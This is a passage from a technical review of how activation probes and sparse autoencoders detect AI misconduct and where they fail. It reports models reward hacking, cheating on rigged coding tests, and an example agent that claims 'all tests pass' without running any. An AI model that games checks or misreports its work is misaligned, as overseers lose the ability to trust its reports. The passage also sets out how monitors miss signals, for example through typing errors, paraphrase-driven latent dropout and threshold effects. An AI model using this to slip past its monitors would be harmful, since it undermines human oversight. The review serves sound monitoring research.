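The researchers also varied the detection threshold, setting it so that a chosen fraction of the tokens inside labelled regions exceeded it. F1 usually peaked when this fraction was 5–10%. Lowering the threshold let in more of the genuine tokens, but also more interference from images and texts without the concept. According to DebugML, the group's research blog, fewer than one in five of the concept's tokens exceeded the tuned threshold in most images and texts.

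This is good evidence that detection can be accurate even when the signal is weak on most tokens. It doesn't show that the other 90–95% of tokens are useless, because every setting in that comparison used only the highest score. A method that learned to weight several tokens might get useful information from them.

The datasets also suit a highest-score rule. For GoEmotions, the researchers had GPT-4o surround each emotional comment with strictly neutral sentences, because most public text datasets don't label individual passages. This padding lowers the average score without changing the highest one. In several datasets, the researchers dropped concepts with fewer than 100 to 300 examples. The concepts also had to be ones people could point to. An annotator can highlight wood or gratitude, but may not be able to highlight an agent's intention to mislead.

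Even with these advantages, the GoEmotions score is low. An F1 of 0.45 could mean that a monitor misses 55% of cases and that 55% of its alarms are false. The score is low partly because each emotion is rare. If an emotion appeared in 3% of comments, those figures would correspond to a recall of 45% at a false positive rate of 1.7%, which is not unusual for a probe. But the monitor would still miss more than half the cases, even though each contains a passage that a person labelled with the emotion.

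### Reward hacking

The models in these experiments were processing photographs and essays that other people had produced, so none of the experiments involves a concept that guides a model's behaviour. The closest test on misconduct is Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026). Reward hacking means satisfying the measure used to score a task without doing the task as intended. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that monitors of this kind work.

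The study covered three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. This included models recognising that they were in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions word for word from memory when told to solve the problem themselves. Another setting from the same research, described in *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), is easier to score. A model receives a programming problem together with a function that returns the answer, and any solution that calls the function counts as a hack.

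To find a direction for reward hacking, Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The researchers then searched internet text for the passages that scored highest along this direction. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when a speed test is running. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and cheated by hiding information in an almost imperceptible signal. Neither passage looks like the code examples, which suggests the direction captures a general idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that a second language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning.

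That supports the view that common misconduct leaves a clear internal signal, but it is weaker evidence that all misconduct does. Every behaviour on Goodfire's list is recognisable from what the model writes or does, and a model that reasons at length about hidden tests produces many tokens on which the concept could be strong. Nobody would have labelled a hack too subtle to recognise, so it would not count as a missed case.

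The internet passages also suggest a problem with the highest-score rule, because they are harmless but score very high. An agent helping a user write an article about benchmark cheating might score as high as an agent that is cheating, so the operator may have to set the threshold above the scores that discussion alone produces. The gap between a concept's peak scores during misconduct and during discussion then matters more than how high the concept peaks.

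*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) supports this view from outside Goodfire. Qu prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model without using any model-generated hacking examples. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common in a later version, and the unchanged monitor could detect and locate it. This shows that the signal was readable, but not necessarily that it was concentrated in one token, because the monitor follows a compressed summary of the activations over time.

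### When a strong concept does not mark the act

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied a concept that can be read from a model's activations and influences its behaviour, but found that they could not identify cheating from the concept's level. They had language models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of hacking, and used the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story as a direction for "task badness". They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Subtracting the direction from the model's activations reduced cheating on one task from 97% to 39% of runs, so the concept appears to guide behaviour.

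The average score in cheating runs rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's typical length in the ten turns before a hack. But 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so an alarm at that level would flag most of them. The rise within a run was more informative than the level, with an AUROC of 0.77. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the score was about as high in honest failures as in hacks.

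This result shows that a concept can influence a behaviour without a high score for the concept indicating that behaviour. A high score indicates misconduct only if the concept is strong during misconduct and rarely strong otherwise. A direction for the pressure that precedes cheating is less likely to meet this condition than a direction for cheating itself, because a task can go badly for an honest agent too. It would therefore be unfair to treat the pressure direction as a failed cheating detector.

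In some cases, the expected peak never appeared. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026) tested a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original. The direction's score stayed below the threshold in all 143 audited contexts just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the researchers wrote the beginning of an unsafe response and the model continued it. One explanation is that no relevant concept was strong at those points. A wrong direction would explain the result equally well, because a direction that distinguishes two models need not be the one along which either model represents an unsafe action.

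### Concepts that no single token expresses

Some concepts depend on the whole of a text. In *Detecting high-stakes interactions with activation probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect high-stakes conversations. Probes that used the highest token score performed worse than their better designs. They suggest that a few intense tokens don't carry the context needed to judge the stakes. Their best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Taking maximum scores can still be the right choice for other targets. Google DeepMind's MultiMax probes use them to detect cyberattack requests, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

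Sarcasm was a similar exception in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. The highest token score gave the best average result in only one of eight configurations, although the differences were often within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that their artificially extended texts are partly responsible, but could not establish the cause. The result would make sense, because sarcasm often lies in a mismatch between a sentence and its context.

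Subtle misconduct may have the same structure. Suppose an agent writes a report that slightly overstates its results throughout, so that the concept of misleading the reader has strength 0.2 on 100 of the 1,000 tokens and no higher on the rest. In the worked example, the highest-score rule, which works best when a concept is clear on one token, would catch this report only 14% of the time. Averaging would catch it 96% of the time, though it would be less reliable in practice because real cross-talk is correlated between tokens.

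The view could still be right about this agent if the slant began with a decision. The agent may have read an unfavourable result and decided to play it down, and the concept could be strong at that point even if it is faint in the finished report. A monitor that scores only the report would miss that point. To have a chance of catching it, the monitor must also score the test output the agent reads and any reasoning it writes before the report.

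## The view that monitors miss concepts by misreading them

On the third view, many misses attributed to a concept's weakness happen because the probe points in the wrong direction, reads the wrong token or applies too simple a rule. If so, they should be easy to fix, because an operator can retrain a probe in minutes, whereas they can't reduce the number of concepts that share a layer.

### Two concepts in one dimension

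The one-dimensional model from Shi and colleagues shows how much detection can depend on how a monitor reads the activation. In this model, one concept pushes the activation up and another pushes it down. Each concept is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and has strength 1 whenever it is present, so the activation is $h = \rho_1 - \rho_2$.

The best linear readout of concept 1 explains a share of its variance equal to the squared correlation between $\rho_1$ and $h$. Each concept has variance $p(1-p)$, and the activation has twice that because both concepts contribute. The covariance of $\rho_1$ and $h$ is also $p(1-p)$, so

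$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \times 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The probability cancels, so rarity doesn't help. The readout has to give an activation of −1 a lower estimate than an activation of 0, although concept 1 is absent at −1 and almost always absent at 0.

A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU decoder reads concept 1 as $\max(h, 0)$ and concept 2 as $\max(-h, 0)$. It makes a mistake only when both concepts are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. Dividing that error by the concept's variance gives

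$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 89% when each concept is present a tenth of the time, and it approaches 100% as the concepts become rarer.

A monitor loses less than this contrast suggests, because its threshold already serves the same purpose as the ReLU. A monitor that flags concept 1 when $h$ exceeds 0.5 catches it whenever concept 2 is absent, and never flags it when it is absent. At $p = 0.01$, this gives 99% recall and no false alarms, even though the same linear score explains only half the variance. Likewise, adding an offset and a nonlinear function to each probe barely changes the worst-case limit that Garg and colleagues prove for linear probes.

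Decoders gain more by considering several concepts together. In the earlier example with two directions 120 degrees apart, a concept at strength 1 read as −1 because the other concept had strength 4. If we add a third direction 120 degrees from both, and assume that strengths are never negative and at most two concepts are active at once, each pair of directions encloses a separate third of the plane. The activation lies in the third between concepts 1 and 2, so both must be active, and only strengths of 1 and 4 produce it. No linear probe can correctly detect whether concept 1 is active for every activation, because concept 1 is active across two thirds of the plane and a straight boundary through the origin encloses only half.

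Even joint decoding can fail. Shi and colleagues point out that if all three concepts are active at equal strength, they sum to zero. The activation is then the same as if none were active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

### Sparse inference against linear probes

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compared joint decoding with linear probes on synthetic data. They built each activation from ten active concepts out of as many as 10,000, with random directions and strengths between 0 and 1. Because they had chosen the directions themselves, they could give a decoder the true dictionary. The decoder then used sparse inference, which looks for the strengths that minimise

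$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\| h - \sum_j \rho_j w_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\rho_j|$$

The first term penalises any part of the activation left unexplained, and the second penalises explanations that use a lot of total strength. Once one concept accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer counts as evidence for neighbouring concepts. A linear probe can't make this adjustment case by case, because its direction is fixed. However, sparse inference requires more computation, since it takes a hundred or more rounds of adjustment for every activation.

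The study's main score is the average correlation between the recovered strengths and the true ones. At 10,000 concepts, linear probes scored 0.07, even though they were trained on the true strengths. Sparse inference with the true dictionary scored at least 0.83 at every size. It also allowed about 97% accuracy in judging whether a chosen concept's strength was above 0.5, even in combinations of concepts absent from the training data. When the decoder had to learn the dictionary from the activations, its correlation score at 10,000 concepts fell to about 0.3.

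Linear probes scored only 0.07, but they had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the same yes-or-no question. Part of the gap arises because each concept is rare. With ten of 10,000 concepts active, a typical concept is absent from 99.9% of samples, so noise in those samples dominates the correlation. AUROC compares present cases with absent ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the earlier worked example, an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a recall of about 40% at a 1% false positive rate, which is poor for a monitor but much better than chance.

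The synthetic setting also favours sparse inference, because the concepts account for the whole activation. Sparse inference still misses the faintest concepts. If a concept overlaps with no other, the formula lowers its strength by $\lambda$ and sets anything smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a value the researchers used, a concept at strength 0.08 would be recorded as absent.

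Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that real language models are in the range where the choice of decoder matters. They estimate that with 100 of a million concepts active, sparse inference needs about 920 dimensions and linear readouts need about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096. Both estimates set unknown constants to 1. The paper's own experiments suggest a constant of about 2 for sparse inference, which would still keep the requirement well below 4,096. The linear estimate, however, is for the worst combination of concepts, and typical text needs fewer dimensions.

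On real activations, sparse inference with a learned dictionary beat linear probes by an average of only 0.17 percentage points across eight text-classification tasks, both on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, another small open model. These tasks contained no deliberately unfamiliar combinations of concepts, so they didn't test the case where sparse inference should help most.

### Typing errors

Typing errors are a useful test in trained models because they barely change what a message means. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and scams, from ordinary requests, using a single activation in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. They then added about three small typing errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. These included hitting a neighbouring key and typing a full stop instead of a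 question mark.

Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Resetting the threshold couldn't close the gap. In a separate check on three models, which also included much heavier typing errors, a judge model found that in 94.6% of cases the models themselves still interpreted the request the same way.

At a mistyped token, the activation kept about the same length but rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Ten tokens later, the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. The researchers tried several ways to recover the lost recall.

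| Monitor | Recall lost to typing errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 12.0 |
| Small neural network reading the same token | 12.5 |
| Linear probe retrained on prompts with typing errors | 3.7 |
| Linear probe retrained to read the end of an added 30-token suffix | 0.6 |
| Probes that combine all the message's tokens | 0.3–0.5 |

The small neural network did no better than the linear probe, so the linear rule wasn't the problem. Retraining at the same token recovered about eight of the 12 points, so most of the signal was still there in a direction the original probe had not learned. The other 3.7 points may be missing because malicious intent is weaker at a mistyped token or because the retrained probe needed more examples. The signal was clear a few tokens later, as the view that concepts are strong somewhere predicts.

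Combining tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. When David and colleagues put a typing error in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the original probe. Probes that could give more weight to the most informative tokens lost just under four points.

A change of dataset hurt detection far more than typing errors did. The researchers also tested the original probe design on sources left out of its training. On the seven sources that contained both malicious and ordinary prompts, average recall was 38.9% at a 1% false positive rate, before they added any typing errors.

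### Harmful and legitimate requests on one topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 pairs of requests that language models drafted and Schwarz reviewed by hand. The requests in a pair share a topic, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it after an attack use much the same vocabulary.

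Schwarz trained probes on five models with a much broader contrast, between openly harmful requests and everyday instructions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. Thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests caught 94–100% of those in the pairs, but also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of harmless requests in the broad test, so an operator would have had no warning of these false positives.

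The errors so far are false alarms, but when the operator raises the threshold to spare legitimate users, the monitor misses more harmful requests. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs would mean recall of only 6–21% at a 1% false positive rate. Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the broad data. They flagged 0–21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

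The broad training data probably taught the probes to detect dangerous topics, because topic and harm were correlated in it. The probes also picked up something about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked for all the pairs.

Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs from three of the models. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs, which suggests that the activations contained the distinction and the original probes missed it. Without this result, the original probes' scores could also mean that harmful intent is a weak signal under strong interference from the topic.

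The new probes may have learned quirks of wording in synthetic text, because classifiers that used only counts of words or character sequences also reached about 0.95 when trained on the matched pairs, and adding activations did not measurably improve them. Another probe partly avoids this problem because it was not trained on the pairs. It was fitted to about 3,000 separate requests, with a correction for how activations normally vary, and reached 0.945 to 0.974. The correction works much like the linear discriminant formula and could turn the probe away from directions that mostly reflect topic. But this probe also used different training data and a different way of combining tokens, so the correction may not be the only reason for its high score.

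### Activation oracles

A monitor can also be a language model. One example is an activation oracle, which is trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then gave oracles the activations and asked for the word.

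An oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B gave the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy that hid the same word did so only 35% of the time. A plausible explanation for the lowest rate is that a word present throughout an oracle's training data doesn't help it answer any particular question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

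The word was still present inside the oracles. A linear probe on a late layer of those trained on the word-hiding copies identified the word 90–100% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On prompts unrelated to the word, the probe was right 60–69% of the time. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made it more likely to give the right word, so the error seems to arise between the oracle's internal representation and its answer.

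The probe figures may be too high. Activations from the same ten copies of Qwen3-8B appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could partly have recognised the copy instead of the word. The original oracle's 94% is stronger evidence that the word was readable, because that oracle had never trained on any of the copies.

### Tests that separate weakness from misreading

In all three studies, a linear probe found most of what the failing monitor missed once it was trained on suitable data or applied to a better token. None of the studies needed a nonlinear decoder, although the one-dimensional example might suggest that one is necessary. But when a monitor misses a single case, the operator has to test whether the same explanation applies.

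**Retraining the probe on missed cases** can show whether the concept was readable. If the new probe easily separates those cases from harmless texts, it was. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fine-tuned two language models while keeping their probes fixed. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the comparisons, depending on the fine-tuning method, and retrained probes recovered most of the loss. In a targeted set of tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any labels, which would have been impossible if fine-tuning had erased the concepts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also reports that, after models had trained against a detector, a newly fitted probe still separated harmful from benign texts almost as well as in the original model.

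Retraining can mislead in two ways. The new probe may succeed by using something other than the concept, as the word-count results suggest, so it should be compared with a text-only classifier. It may also succeed even though the concept is weak, as in the earlier worked example, where a probe that cancelled common interference raised recall without any change in the concept's strength. Measuring how far the missed cases lie from harmless ones along the new direction helps separate weakness from misreading. Misreading is the better explanation if they are as far away as the cases the old probe caught, but if they are much closer, the concept is probably weak.

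When a nonlinear decoder finds a concept that linear ones miss, the linear decoders are the cause of the miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. In five of 72 cases, a small neural network could recover the task's answer from unmodified activations where simpler decoders could not. In another five, every decoder failed even though adding the vector worked. In those cases, the answer may have been present in a form the decoders could not read, or it may have been absent until the vector was added.

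Other comparisons have found almost no benefit from nonlinear probes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to predict from activations whether a model's medical answers were correct. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.720 and the best nonlinear probe 0.734. This suggests that the signal limited performance more than the decoder did, at least for the activations and decoders the study used.

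**The operator can compare AUROC with recall at the threshold.** For Duan's monitor for high-stakes requests, the median loss across all model updates was 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. When recall falls this much more than AUROC, the operator should reset the threshold using harmless texts similar to those that caused the problem. If recall recovers, the threshold was wrong. If it doesn't, a high AUROC doesn't identify the cause, because weak concepts produced the same pattern in the worked example. A low AUROC shows that the probe ranks cases badly, but not why.

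Scaling up a concept reveals a misaligned probe only if the researcher adds a fixed amount of the concept instead of multiplying what is there. Suppose the threshold is 0.36 and two missed cases both score 0.30. In the first, the probe is perfectly aligned and the concept has strength 0.3. In the second, the concept has strength 1.7, but the probe points 80 degrees away from it. Doubling the concept's strength raises both scores to about 0.6, well above the threshold. Adding 0.3 to the strength raises the first score to 0.60 but the second only to 0.35, which is still below the threshold.

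The difficulty is that the researcher has to know the concept's direction. The probe's own direction is no substitute, because using it would raise the score by the full amount however badly the probe was aligned with the concept. The researcher can instead make the text express the concept more blatantly and see whether the score rises, although rewriting a text changes other concepts too.

### The missing dictionary

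Someone who blames interference can accept all this and reply that a better decoder needs a dictionary nobody has. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with up to 500 concepts, sparse inference with a learned dictionary reached 92% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. But at 5,000 concepts, the cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.25 (an angle of roughly 76 degrees), so a readout along a learned direction picks up about a quarter of a concept's strength.

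Sparse autoencoders had the same problem. Replacing their encoders with sparse inference helped little, because the inference still used the wrong directions. The exception was a design that keeps a fixed number of latents active, which learned good directions for 100 concepts but not for 5,000.

The failure is worst for rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data in which some concepts were much more common than others. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. Misconduct is rare in ordinary text, so a learned dictionary is likely to lack concepts related to it.

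In that situation, it matters little to an operator whether the concept was weak or misread, because the information is in the activation but no available decoder extracts it. A probe for a single concept works without a full dictionary, as the retrained probes show, but training it requires labelled examples of the kind of case the monitor misses. An operator may have none until someone discovers the misconduct in another way.

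## How recall falls near the threshold of a probe or dictionary

A dictionary that includes the right concept is useful only if the concept's latent is active when the concept is present. The latent is active only above a cutoff, much as a probe raises an alarm only above a threshold. The three views disagree first about how quickly detection fails as a concept's strength falls towards the cutoff or threshold. The worked example of interference predicted a steep fall, and there is now some evidence from real models.

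### How the cutoff works

An SAE's selection rule sets the cutoff. The TopK rule keeps only the $k$ largest scores on each token, and researchers call $k$ the active budget. It also zeroes any negative scores among those $k$.

BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens during training, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. After training, developers often switch to a fixed threshold, because otherwise the latents active on one prompt would depend on the other prompts in the batch. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) sets this threshold by averaging the smallest positive scores that BatchTopK keeps in each of several test batches, which gave 0.785 for one SAE. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

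Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, describe such rules with a margin:

$$m_i = a_i - c_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's score and $c_i$ is the cutoff it has to exceed. With JumpReLU, $c_i$ is the latent's own threshold. With TopK, $c_i$ is the $k$th largest score among the other latents, so it can change even when $a_i$ doesn't.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the coding agent that reports "all tests pass" without running any then words its report more formally.

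| Latent | Score, original wording | Score, formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Status reports | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Claims without evidence | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Formal English | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The latent for claims without evidence scores 3.4 in both versions, but TopK keeps it active in the first and sets it to zero in the second. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 keeps it active in both, and a probe along the same direction would also give both versions the same score. If every score halved, TopK would still select the latent in the first version because the ranking would be unchanged, but JumpReLU would drop it from both because 1.7 is below 2.5.

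### Sensitivity to paraphrase

Huang and colleagues measured how often latents drop out when a text changes its wording but keeps its meaning. They define the sensitivity of latent $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\,[A_i(x')=1]$$

where $A_i(x)=1$ means that the latent is active on text $x$, and $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$. A sensitivity of 0.65 means that a latent active on a text is also active on 65% of its paraphrases. This resembles recall, except that the latent's own response to the original text serves as the truth. A latent that misses the concept in both versions doesn't lower the score.

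The main experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose activations have only 768 dimensions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which the researchers checked by hand. They averaged each text's activations into one vector before applying the SAE, and grouped latents by how often each was active. Rare latents are active on 0.5–5% of activations and common ones on at least half.

Developers who scale up an SAE tend to increase the number of latents and the active budget together. Going from 3,072 latents with a budget of 32 to 12,288 latents with a budget of 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585. Sensitivity fell less for common latents, from 0.998 to 0.956. Their stability is not very informative, because a latent that is active on most text will usually be active on a paraphrase, whatever the paraphrase is about. The larger dictionary also had only 24 common latents.

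To separate the two changes, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three budgets.

| Active budget | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near-tie, the last latent selected outscored the first one rejected by less than 0.01. Sensitivity varied by only 1.9 percentage points across widths but fell by 14.8 points as the budget grew. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a developer who chose SAEs by reconstruction error alone would pick those with the least stable rare latents.

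### Dropout by distance from the cutoff

Huang and colleagues sorted latents by how far they scored above the cutoff on the original text, then counted how many the SAE no longer selected on the paraphrase. This comparison gives the most useful result on weak concepts, though it doesn't involve rarity.

| Margin on the original text | Dropped out | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase |
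|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.16–0.34 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.34–0.56 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.56–0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.88–1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31–2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.10–4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| 4.47–62.3 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

A latent's chance of dropping out rises steeply as its margin shrinks, and this relationship held across GPT-2's layers. The margin predicted dropout with an AUROC of 0.728 at the main layer and 0.747–0.850 at six others.

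However, 94.1% is suspiciously high. If paraphrasing moved margins up as often as down, a latent right at the cutoff would drop out about half the time. Huang and colleagues model the change in a latent's margin as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{dropout}] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m$ close to zero, a dropout rate of 94% requires $\mu$ to be about $-1.6\sigma$, so these latents almost always lose ground. The likely reason is that they cleared the cutoff partly through an accident of the original wording, which the paraphrase removed. In that case, many of them were never good evidence of a concept in the first place.

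The table also seems to include inactive latents. Its rows add up to 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the study's 295 paraphrase pairs. This suggests that the table covers every selected latent, including those whose negative scores the SAE set to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a substantial share of the candidates for dropout had scores of zero or below.

A smaller test on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B avoids this problem because it counts only latents above their thresholds. Dropout was about 24% overall, ranging from 61.8% for the tenth of cases nearest the threshold to 1.5% for the tenth farthest from it. The rate near the threshold is probably the best available estimate of how unreliable a barely active latent is, and it is still high enough that a monitor shouldn't depend on one.

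### A repair that also raises false activations

Huang and colleagues then trained the SAE on pairs of texts and paraphrases, with a penalty whenever a latent active on the original failed to outscore the latents just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The baseline SAEs had scored 0.585 on the earlier set of texts, so sensitivity depends heavily on the texts, and comparisons between sets mean little.

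Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff lowered rare-latent sensitivity on the earlier texts to 0.428 and quadrupled the reconstruction error. The targeted method had little effect outside GPT-2, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B.

For a monitor, the more serious problem is false activations. In a related measurement on rare latents, the repair raised the share still active on a true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the gain therefore looks like what an operator would get from lowering a threshold, although the researchers report few false positives in a separate check on unrelated text. The 45.2% rate before the repair also casts some doubt on the whole set-up, because it shows that latents that are rare on single tokens are evidently not rare on averaged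 activations, which may be similar even for unrelated texts.

Rare latents are a poor stand-in for weak concepts, because a rare concept can be strong whenever it occurs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the rare synthetic concepts that SAEs failed to learn were as strong as the common ones, and a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the concepts when they were equally frequent. Rarity alone can therefore keep a strong concept out of a dictionary, and changing the cutoff would not recover it.

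### Clear cases that a latent misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents on text that should easily activate them. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten with the strongest activations they could find, and had a language model write ten new passages like them. In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested were easy to interpret. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

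Poor imitation of a latent's real examples doesn't explain why some passages failed to activate it. In a blind test, people rated 79% of those passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the latent.

Only 6% of the interpretable latents did this badly, so most are reliable on clear examples. But an operator who picks a latent by looking at the passages that activate it can't tell whether it is one of the 82. The study also leaves out the harder cases. It excluded 79% of latents in the widest SAEs because they were too rare or stopped activating when the researchers shortened the passages, and it did not account for how strongly a passage activated a latent.

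Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a given width, it was higher when more latents were active per token, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. A difference in sampling could explain the conflict. Tian and colleagues mostly start from a latent's strongest examples, which are further above the cutoff when more latents are allowed to be active. Huang and colleagues count every active latent, so allowing more adds marginal ones that would otherwise have been zero in both versions of the text. If this explanation is right, allowing more active latents doesn't necessarily make a monitor miss more clear cases, but it does make the weakest active latents less trustworthy.

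### What weak activations still reveal

A weak activation can be meaningful even if it is unstable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked people and language models to identify which of five short passages did not activate a given latent. The other four activated it at similar strengths. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

People were right 65% of the time on average and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. Language models were up to 20% less accurate on the weakest tenth of activations than on the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even on the weakest tenth.

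This is good evidence that weakly active latents often indicate the right concept. The test didn't measure recall, because it included no passages that contained the concept but scored below the cutoff. Still, if scores just above the cutoff are informative, scores just below it probably are too, and an SAE discards those. The latents came from SmolLM2, a very small model with 135 million parameters.

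### Adding an adjective

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns to make their meaning more specific, for example by changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, the noun usually lost 20–60% of its active latents, and more as the researchers added further adjectives.

They then applied the same SAE to earlier layers. In the middle of the model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so a monitor that read several layers could have caught them. This fits the view that concepts are strong at some layer. Reading earlier layers would not have helped with the other 40%.

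Among the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% scored near zero on the noun, and only a few were clearly negative. So the signal had usually faded rather than been pushed well below zero by another concept. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference alone is unlikely to explain losses this large.

For a JumpReLU SAE, however, "near zero" means any score between minus the threshold and plus the threshold. That range includes latents that barely missed the cutoff as well as latents with no signal left. A probe could still use the first kind of score but not the second, and the study doesn't separate them. Its main results also come from a model with only 270 million parameters, although larger models showed broadly similar trends.

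### Feature absorption and what followed

In 2024, the best-known explanation for gaps like these was feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead.

The "short" latent had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Its alignment with that direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that part, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The SAE's output therefore still contained the information, but it was in the "short" latent instead of the main one, which an operator would have been watching.

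SAE training favors this arrangement. "Short" always starts with S, so one latent that represents both facts reconstructs the activation as well as two separate latents would, with fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested. A latent for deception could likewise fail to activate on, for example, falsified test results if the dictionary also had a latent for them.

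"A is for Absorption" found that SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have high precision and low recall when identifying a token's first letter, while SAEs with many tended to have low precision and high recall. No SAE matched a linear probe on this task.

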